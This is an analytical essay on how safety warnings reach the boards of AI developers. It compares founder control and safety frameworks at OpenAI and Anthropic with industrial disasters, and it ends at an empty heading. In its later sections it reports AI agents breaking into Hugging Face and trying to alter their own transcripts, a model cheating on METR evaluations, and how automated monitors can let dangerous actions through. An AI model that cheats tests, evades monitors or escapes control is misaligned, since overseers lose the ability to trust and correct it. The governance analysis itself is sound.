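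One way to find out what directors need to know is to change one detail at a time and ask whether their decision might change. If the flaws were in a different manufacturer's equipment, the board would face the same choice. But if the model had succeeded only once in 40 attempts, or if all five testers thought real networks were much harder to attack, the directors might reasonably release it on time. They might also decide differently if the delay were eight months instead of eight weeks. They therefore need to know how capable the model is, how the testers disagree and what the terms of the decision are, but not the prompts or the names of the flaws.

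Occasionally the method does matter. The two doubtful testers might object that their colleagues had given the model an administrator's password, which a real attacker would not have. The board would then need to know about the password, but still not the prompts. If the dispute were more technical, one director with the right expertise could read the full method in the company's offices and advise the others. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for outside auditors, where only part of the team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

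They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This seems riskier for directors, because the summary would add another layer at which a warning could be weakened, and the model that wrote it might well come from the company they are supposed to oversee.

Even without the method, the report would be sensitive. An attacker would learn from it that the model was worth stealing, and it might move the company's share price. But directors of large companies regularly handle similar secrets, such as merger plans. The nuclear industry has also tried to separate sensitive details from what others need to know. Kierans and colleagues describe Decker and Rauhut's template for documents that show outsiders how a nuclear operator manages risk while protecting sensitive information. AI developers already do this when they redact what outside assessors publish about them.

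Managers might wrongly treat the whole report as being as secret as the method. The directors might then read only that testing had found "some cyber capability", that the details were restricted and that safeguards were in place. They would not know whether the model had succeeded once or 12 times, or that the security team wanted to delay the release. BP's directors received misleading figures, but they could at least have asked where the figures came from.

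### Who decides who needs to know

Dividing a report in this way helps only if somebody has found the problem and written it down. Restricting who can see a project makes leaks less likely, but it also makes warnings less likely because fewer people might notice a problem. As an invented example, suppose each person who can see a project has an independent 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw. If 60 people can see it, the chance that at least one of them spots the flaw is about 95%. If only ten can, the chance is about 40%.

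Safety researchers cannot warn anyone about risks in a project they cannot see. A developer could place a few safety staff in every restricted project, although they might come to share the assumptions of the engineers they work with every day. They would also need permission to compare findings with colleagues on other projects. Before the Hugging Face breach, one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not. OpenAI attributes this to weak escalation, not to its access rules, but strict compartments would make such gaps more likely.

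Punishing leaks can have a similar effect. OpenAI parted ways with three researchers whom it accused of breaking its rules (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, October 2026). It suspected the three, all safety researchers, of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing The Wall Street Journal). OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a developer can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. But other staff may now hesitate to discuss a risk even with people entitled to hear about it.

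Defence contractors work under stricter secrecy than AI developers, but their employees can report security problems without going through their managers. Under a federal rule in the eCFR, government agencies run hotlines for these reports, which employees can make without fear of reprisal. The hotlines are for lapses in security, so they might not help an engineer who thought a secret product was unsafe.

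The hardest problem is that the person deciding who needs to know may be someone the board is supposed to oversee. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman reportedly shared most day-to-day security decisions with the chief information security officer, and was also among the executives whom employees had warned about poor monitoring. No public evidence shows that either of them used access rules to keep the warning from the board. But an executive in such a position could refuse a director's request for the details, and the director could not easily tell whether the reason was security or embarrassment.

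At a defence contractor, an executive acting alone cannot exclude a director, because exclusion requires a board resolution and the government receives a copy. An AI developer's board could require such a resolution without any change in the law. It would also need a list of every restricted project and who controls access to each, since directors cannot object to being excluded from a project they don't know about.

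## Whether founder control leaves an informed board powerless

Directors who get past the access rules and read a full report on a dangerous model still need the power to act on it. BP's directors had that power, so after Texas City the main question about the board was what it had known. On the difference view, this question matters less at a company whose founders choose the directors, because the founders could replace directors who knew a release was dangerous and voted to stop it.

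Founder control can come from votes, if the founder's shares let them elect and remove directors, or from influence, if employees and investors would rather lose the board than the founder. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder with no controlling block of votes, in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days.

### The case for expert founders

Founder control could also help warnings reach someone able to stop a release. In the earlier invented example, warnings had to pass through four layers of management. A founder who reads test results and talks to the researchers might cut that to two, and then 49 warnings out of 100 would get through instead of 24.

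Some of Anthropic's founders do technical work, whereas BP's board had no comparable expertise. Tom Brown is chief compute officer and Chris Olah is responsible for important research, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report.

Founders' votes may also protect a cautious decision. Holding back a model costs money, and directors of an ordinary company might fear that investors would replace them for it. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot replace its directors, and the company warned them in its prospectus that its structure might lead to decisions against their financial interests. It also disclosed that it had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and had chosen not to build image and video generators. Limiting Mythos Preview is the better evidence of caution, since not building the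 generators also saved computing power for other work.

Founders with enough votes to resist investors who want a faster release can also resist directors who want a slower one. A founder who has heard a warning and thinks it is wrong may be harder to persuade than one who has never heard it.

### What Helen Toner says the board was not told

OpenAI's board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed him, gave details in a May 2024 interview. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman did not tell the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes,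 so they could not tell how well those processes worked. According to Toner, Altman could always explain away a single incident, but after years of such incidents, all four directors had concluded that they could not believe him.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied in The Economist that month. They wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They rejected Toner's claims and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. It thought the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman,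 but that his conduct had not required it.

Toner's complaint about ChatGPT is probably her weakest. If staff expected a minor research preview, leaving it out of the board's papers was the kind of filtering directors rely on, although the episode shows how much they depend on whoever decides what is minor. Her complaint about safety processes matters more, and Taylor and Summers barely address it in their reply. Their six months of contact with Altman began after his return, when he had good reason to be frank with a new board. WilmerHale's conclusion also contradicts Toner less than it seems to. Directors could lose trust in a chief executive because he misdescribed the safety processes, without believing that any product was unsafe.

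### Sworn testimony

More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit went to trial. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. Altman testified that the board had given him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026).

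CBS News reported that the jury also heard from Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four. In a deposition covered by Lopatto (2026), Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the methods were that rough, even a candid chief executive would have struggled to tell directors how safe a model was.

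Murati's testimony supports Toner on Altman's general candour. It supports the claim about safety processes less strongly, because an executive who misleads colleagues about one matter may still be truthful with directors about another. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But the case concerned OpenAI's change of purpose, so the result does not settle what Altman told the board.

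Nobody disputes that the directors gave a lack of candour as their reason for dismissing Altman. Taylor and Summers explained why the ChatGPT launch had seemed minor, but did not say that the board had known about it. The parties still disagree about whether Altman gave the directors false information on safety. Fortune (2026) reported that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, while WilmerHale concluded that they were not.

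### How the board lost

Altman returned four days after the board dismissed him. Fortune reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors had also pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

These directors had more legal power than most because their nonprofit controlled the business and investors could not vote them out. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have kept their authority over a company with almost no employees. The employees could have gone on building similar models under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

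Better information might have helped the directors. WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an accusation the directors had barely explained, and many had a financial stake in the company's survival. A documented record of false statements might have changed some minds. By Toner's account, however, the directors were badly informed, which also left them with little evidence to show anyone else. The episode is therefore a poor example of a well-informed board that could not act.

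### Who chooses the directors now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the business. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the foundation owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. No founder can outvote the foundation, though its control would not prevent staff from threatening to leave again. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who attends the commercial board without a vote.

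Anthropic divides power between its founders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to put the public's interests ahead of profit but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Through a special share, they elect and can remove four of the seven directors.

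Shareholders elect the other three directors, but seven founders control the result. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain for a period of 90 days.

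Founders can therefore control the company while owning little of it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so four founders would together own about 6% of Anthropic, yet could decide any general shareholder vote.

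Founders have long controlled other AI developers through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent. Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in 2026 in an offering that concentrated power with him, according to Ya Libnan. These arrangements are common across the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

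A company can resist a warning that everyone has heard, as Meta did over children's safety. Ya Libnan reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise the subject at Meta's annual meetings and that the company pushed back. The shareholders delivered their warning in public, so no layer of management filtered it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta might have resisted the warning even without a controlling founder, but other shareholders would then have had a realistic chance of forcing it to act.

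### The director who could decide a split

The trust's four seats form a majority of the board, but its control of one of them is conditional. Anthropic's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and refer the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on this committee, but Anthropic has used an exemption to appoint its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, to it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

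If the board split over a release according to who had chosen each director, the founders' three directors would oppose three of the trust's directors, and the designated director would decide. Directors need not vote with whoever appointed them, but if the trust wanted to replace the designated director, the employees might make the final decision. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

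OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023, but Anthropic's might not do the same. At least one senior Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, has publicly criticised the company's safety planning. Employees with such doubts could side with the trust if they knew what the dispute was about.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still vacant in October. That left the trust with three of the six serving directors. Under the rules in force before the company went public, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director with no conflict of interest. During those months the trust could not have outvoted the other directors, even though nobody had challenged its rights.

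Observers disagree about how much Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it must work mainly by choosing and advising directors. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. A writer called loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that, if it exists, it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was unpublished in early October.

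The trust's trustees could require advance notice of certain major actions by the board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). One example, from loops, is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But notice is useful only to someone who can interpret it. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That description recalls the boards of BP and Pike River.

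### One release decision at two companies

Suppose a new model does alarmingly well on a test of hacking ability. The safety staff want to hold it back for two months, and the head of product wants to release it next week.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess a model's risk and recommend safeguards. Altman or a designated substitute would then decide whether the model was safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. If he approved it, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could still halt the release, even if the model met OpenAI's safety thresholds. If Altman refused to comply, the commercial board could dismiss him, and the foundation could replace any directors who refused to do so.

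The committee can use its power only if it learns of the dispute in time. The safety staff report to a chief executive who has already rejected their objection. If he also decides what the committee reads, its members might learn that the model passed every required test but not that anyone wanted to wait.

At Anthropic it is less clear who has the final say. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it and the supporting reports with the board and the trust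 before going ahead.

A director who learned of the safety staff's objection could take it to the full board, which could stop the release with four votes out of seven. If the board refused, the trust could begin replacing the directors it had chosen, but this would probably take longer than the week before launch, especially if the employees had to vote on one of them. The trust could not remove the other three, who would include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. A board majority could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he might remain a director with the founders' support.

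So both companies have a lawful way to stop a release that the chief executive wants. OpenAI's is more direct, because under its agreement with California a committee can halt the release without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trust is better suited to changing the company's direction over several years than to stopping a single release.

### A founder with no one in the way

Founder control also exists outside technology companies. OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. Stockton Rush, the company's founder and chief executive, designed and piloted the vessel. In June 2023, *Titan* imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

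The US Coast Guard's two-year investigation, published in August 2025, concluded that the deaths were preventable. Investigators found that Rush had ignored safety warnings, avoided regulations and been negligent, and would probably have faced criminal charges had he lived (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). He had also threatened people who raised concerns, many of them with lawsuits, according to WCMY. WKOA's *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight* reports that a Coast Guard Reserve officer hired by OceanGate warned Rush in 2017 that the planned *Titanic* dive would be illegal. It also reports the investigators' view that Rush had shown an "escalating disregard for established safety protocols".

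In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected *Titan* and submitted a written report that questioned the safety of its carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate dismissed him within days. Lochridge then complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and the company sued him. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the government had missed an opportunity by not investigating his complaint promptly, since early action might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* dives.

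OceanGate counts against the idea that warnings are more effective when the founder is an expert. Its founder, Rush, both designed the submersible and decided whether it dived. Sensors on the hull recorded strain and the sounds of possible damage, but NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the federal accident investigators' report, identifies the company's flawed analysis of those readings as a safety issue. Rush seems to have believed in the vessel, since he was aboard when it failed. A defender of founder control might answer that he lacked the expertise he thought he had. Even if so, other people can correct a founder's mistake only if he cannot fire them for pointing it out.

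The findings mainly concern Rush's conduct, so they are stronger evidence about a founder who silences critics than about directors who hear a warning and cannot act on it. OceanGate was also a small company with one dominant founder, whereas seven founders share control at Anthropic and none of them can direct the 50.1% vote alone.

Sharing control helps only if the founders judge independently. Suppose each of the seven founders had a 20% chance of wrongly backing a chief executive who had ignored a serious warning. The chance that at least four would do so is about 3% if they judged independently, but 20%, the same as with a single founder, if they always thought alike. Anthropic's founders are probably in between. Reuters calls them close-knit, some have known each other for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister.

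### Who has to hear the warning

Founder control weakens the idea that warning the board is enough. BP's record already cast doubt on this, since a senior executive was warned and did not stop the refinery. But BP's directors could have overruled that executive if they had known what the executive knew, whereas Meta's directors would need Zuckerberg to agree, or at least not to replace them.

Founder control strengthens another part of the industrial lesson, that a second route to the board is of little use if the same person can block both. A founder is better placed than most executives to do this. At OceanGate, Rush was both designer and chief executive, so he could reject a technical objection and fire the person who raised it. If Toner is right, OpenAI's directors got much of what they knew about the safety processes from Altman, whose account they needed to check.

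Where founders have such power, a warning has to reach people the founders cannot easily remove. At OpenAI these are the foundation's directors, and at Anthropic they are the trustees. In a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, employees would also need to hear the warning, because they could again decide the outcome by threatening to leave.

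## Which ways of losing warnings have appeared in AI developers

A warning can reach Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation only if nothing inside the company stops it first. BP's record shows six filters that stopped warnings, and any of them could operate at an AI developer. A filter counts as seen if there is a documented case of it at an AI developer. It counts as plausible but unproven if the conditions for it exist but nobody has shown publicly that it stopped a warning at a developer. It counts as changed in form if it works differently than it did at BP.

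### Tests that understate the danger

BP's injury rate misled managers because it counted injuries from accidents such as falls, when the relevant hazard was the condition of the pipes. Capability evaluations are at least designed to measure the relevant hazard. For example, to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, a developer has it attack test networks.

A low score can still be falsely reassuring, because the model might have done better with other tools or instructions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets Californian and European law, therefore treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

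A model can also make a test unreliable by cheating. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete on its own at least half the time. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. Counting cheated tasks as passes makes a model look more capable than it is, while counting them as failures may make it look less capable. But METR admitted that its measurement had failed, so the result should not have reassured anyone about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack.

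OpenAI's estimate of the danger did more harm. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, such as its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has not said which tests, if any, it based the low estimate on. Because OpenAI used its estimates of risk to decide which runs to monitor, it could not learn from monitoring that a run it thought safe was dangerous.

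Thresholds can also mislead directors. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. Some outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might already have met that definition, but Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first declared a model Critical on 1 September, and that was a different model, Astra. In late July, a director could therefore have read, correctly, that OpenAI had declared no model Critical, even as the company was investigating how its models had broken into another business.

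Astra also shows evaluations working as they should. OpenAI tested the model over a few days in early August, concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An injury rate could not have given this warning. Evaluations can therefore mislead in a different way from injury rates, because they address the right danger but can understate it, and the model being tested can interfere with the result.

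### Who the safety staff answer to

At BP's Texas City refinery, the process safety manager worked under a site leader with commercial targets. OpenAI's safety staff have a more direct route to the company's leadership, set out in its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development, and is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but when it declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

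Before a release, OpenAI staff summarise the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the board has the power to reverse decisions. OpenAI's agreement with California separately lets the committee halt a release. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's remit covers safety and security across the company.

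The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve for a year and may be reappointed, so a member who objects to a release may need to be reappointed by the person who wants that release. The chief executive can decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster".

The committee's power depends largely on asking the right questions. The framework promises it "visibility into processes", but the appendix on decision-making does not require anyone to tell it when the chief executive has overruled the advisory group. Similarly, BP's senior executives could have asked for audit findings that they never saw. OpenAI's employees have an unusual right to request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. A serious disagreement might therefore be easier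 to hide from the directors than from the staff.

Anthropic's framework used to send more information to its directors automatically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from May 2025 that sent release decisions and supporting reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust also received any internal and external feedback before a release went ahead. Directors and trustees therefore received information without first having to know about a problem and ask. The weakness was that the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved releases and oversaw the policy, so it was unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

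Amazon's framework is closer to BP's practice of sending audit findings to the manager of the audited refinery. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the report goes to the senior vice-president responsible for the team developing it, as well as to the chief security officer and company lawyers.

OpenAI may also have scattered its specialists, as BP did when it broke up Amoco's central process safety group. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary of the original 2023 framework, describes a dedicated Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and its spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides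 describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one subject. They disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team. A single head of safety could still bring the three subjects together, whereas BP's scattered specialists had no one in that role.

The reporting line of safety staff is a plausible but unproven cause of lost warnings. OpenAI's chief executive has a great deal of control over the group that advises on releases, but there is no publicly known case in which the group objected and the directors did not hear of it.

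### Alerts that stop near the bottom

Screening at the lowest level is the best documented of the six. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach shows that what staff saw in May and June did not fully reach the leaders handling the July incident. This admission is strong evidence because the company had an incentive to play the failure down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into systems used by a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and into an account on another service.

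OpenAI had written procedures for such events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month as the first sighting, refers to an incident plan under which staff judge an event's severity and notify the appropriate teams. The plan lists employee reports among the ways the company may learn of a problem. It can work only if the people who see something odd recognise it as an incident, which is harder when the event looks routine, as it may have in both OpenAI's hacking tests and the startups at Texas City.

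This filter has therefore appeared in at least one AI developer, OpenAI. The case does not show how often it happens, because investigators looked for missed signs only after an attack had become public.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises, unless the promise also bound the company.

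The next month, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former staff of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. They argued that whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. This would have let directors hear from staff without relying on management.

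The exit agreements are limited evidence about boards, because they restricted what people said after leaving, whereas BP's workers feared the consequences of reporting a problem while they were still there. The signatures on the letter are stronger evidence, because all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Others spoke openly. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024, he accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

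Companies have since changed their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation of it and commits the company to investigating. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 25% for encouraging people to speak up, because the framework did not promise to protect them from retaliation, though a separate company policy might. They gave 90% to Anthropic, whose staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a director. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It had itself put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and one of its founders said in July 2024 that it was removing them.

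A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risk at large AI developers if they report a serious danger. The developers must give those employees an anonymous internal channel, and must generally share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. As written, the law is close to what the letter's signatories requested, although it covers only some staff.

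Fear of speaking therefore appeared in 2024, when current employees withheld their names as they asked for protection. It is harder to judge how much of that fear remains. By 2026 two OpenAI employees were willing to warn executives by email, and Evan Hubinger publicly criticised Anthropic's planning while working there. But OpenAI's parting with three safety researchers that October may have made others more cautious.

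### Safety frameworks as paperwork

A safety framework can improve a company's decisions, but directors can also mistake having one for being safe. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the matter, to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

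The 12 companies' scores for governance, which covers decision-making, audit, board oversight and the freedom to speak up, were mostly low, with a median of 20%. Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 would have scored 75%, so most of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what others have already promised. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

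The study rates companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score better than a careful one with a short framework. The researchers also checked only whether a framework described a process, without judging how good the process was. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, and three of the study's authors had helped to devise the approach behind the study's criteria. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

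Anthropic had promised an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year. Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had written every required report without checking whether the reports were right. This closely resembles BP's audits. At the company's Cherry Point refinery, a file could be in order even though the tests it concerned had not been done.

Evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks is mixed. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had defined adequate safeguards. When Astra appeared to reach that level, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported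 that the company had never before paused development over safety. Some work on Astra continued under new controls, so it is arguable whether this was the full halt described in the framework, but the framework clearly affected what the company did.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but did not do so in time. The 2025 version had already lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous testing of safeguards. A drill before the Hugging Face breach might have shown that on-call staff lacked a clear rule for stopping an evaluation.

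Paper compliance, in which directors believe that a completed form has made a model safe, remains plausible but unproven at AI developers. xAI's omission was a broken promise, which is a different problem.

### What summaries leave out

There is little public evidence of how warnings change between a test and a board paper. OpenAI's staff condense their results for the advisory group, which then writes a recommendation for the chief executive, so detail could be lost at either step. The clearest allegation comes from Helen Toner, who says Altman gave OpenAI's directors inaccurate information about safety processes. His supporters on the later board reject this. Even if Toner is right, one executive misinforming a board differs from what happened at BP, where successive summaries hid the problems at its worst refinery.

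In June 2025, two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a long collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership. It adds less evidence than its length suggests. Nolan notes that the groups drew on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports, and that much of the material was already public. Several entries may therefore come from the same few witnesses. The collection also includes remarks about Altman's fitness to lead, such as Ilya Sutskever's view that Altman should not have "the finger on the button" for very powerful AI, but these do not show what happened to a particular test result.

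It is plausible but unproven that AI developers soften bad evaluation results in summaries. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about evaluations rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Finding out would require comparing the testers' notes with the version that directors read, as the Baker panel partly did at BP. The announcement about Astra suggests that an alarming result can be passed on quickly and intact, but OpenAI was then under intense scrutiny and had good reason to be seen to act.

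### AI systems that sort the alerts

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has used AI to decide which warnings people see. This could filter out warnings in a way that has only a partial precedent in industry. Small detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

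The company needs a system like this because no staff could read everything its agents do. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents take a million actions in a day and ten are dangerous. The first detectors flag nine of the ten, along with 0.1% of the harmless actions, which gives about 1,000 false alarms. The investigators then keep 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, so staff receive about eight real alerts and ten false ones, few enough to check properly. But about two of the ten dangerous actions never reach staff, without anyone deciding to ignore them.

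Refineries and power stations also use software to rank alarms. Unlike a pump, however, an AI agent might learn what its alarm system looks for, and some of the Hugging Face agents tried to alter their own transcripts. OpenAI's framework lists "colluding with oversight models" among the abilities the company wants to study. AI is also doing more of the supervising. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant part in supervising training.

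Sources show that automated investigators decide which alerts to pass on to staff, but so far they document no failure of this practice. It probably brings more warnings to staff than it stops, since OpenAI calculated that its newer monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, but this rule applies only to alerts that the automated investigators consider serious enough to pass on. There is no public evidence that AI systems also write the papers that OpenAI's directors read.

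### The six verdicts

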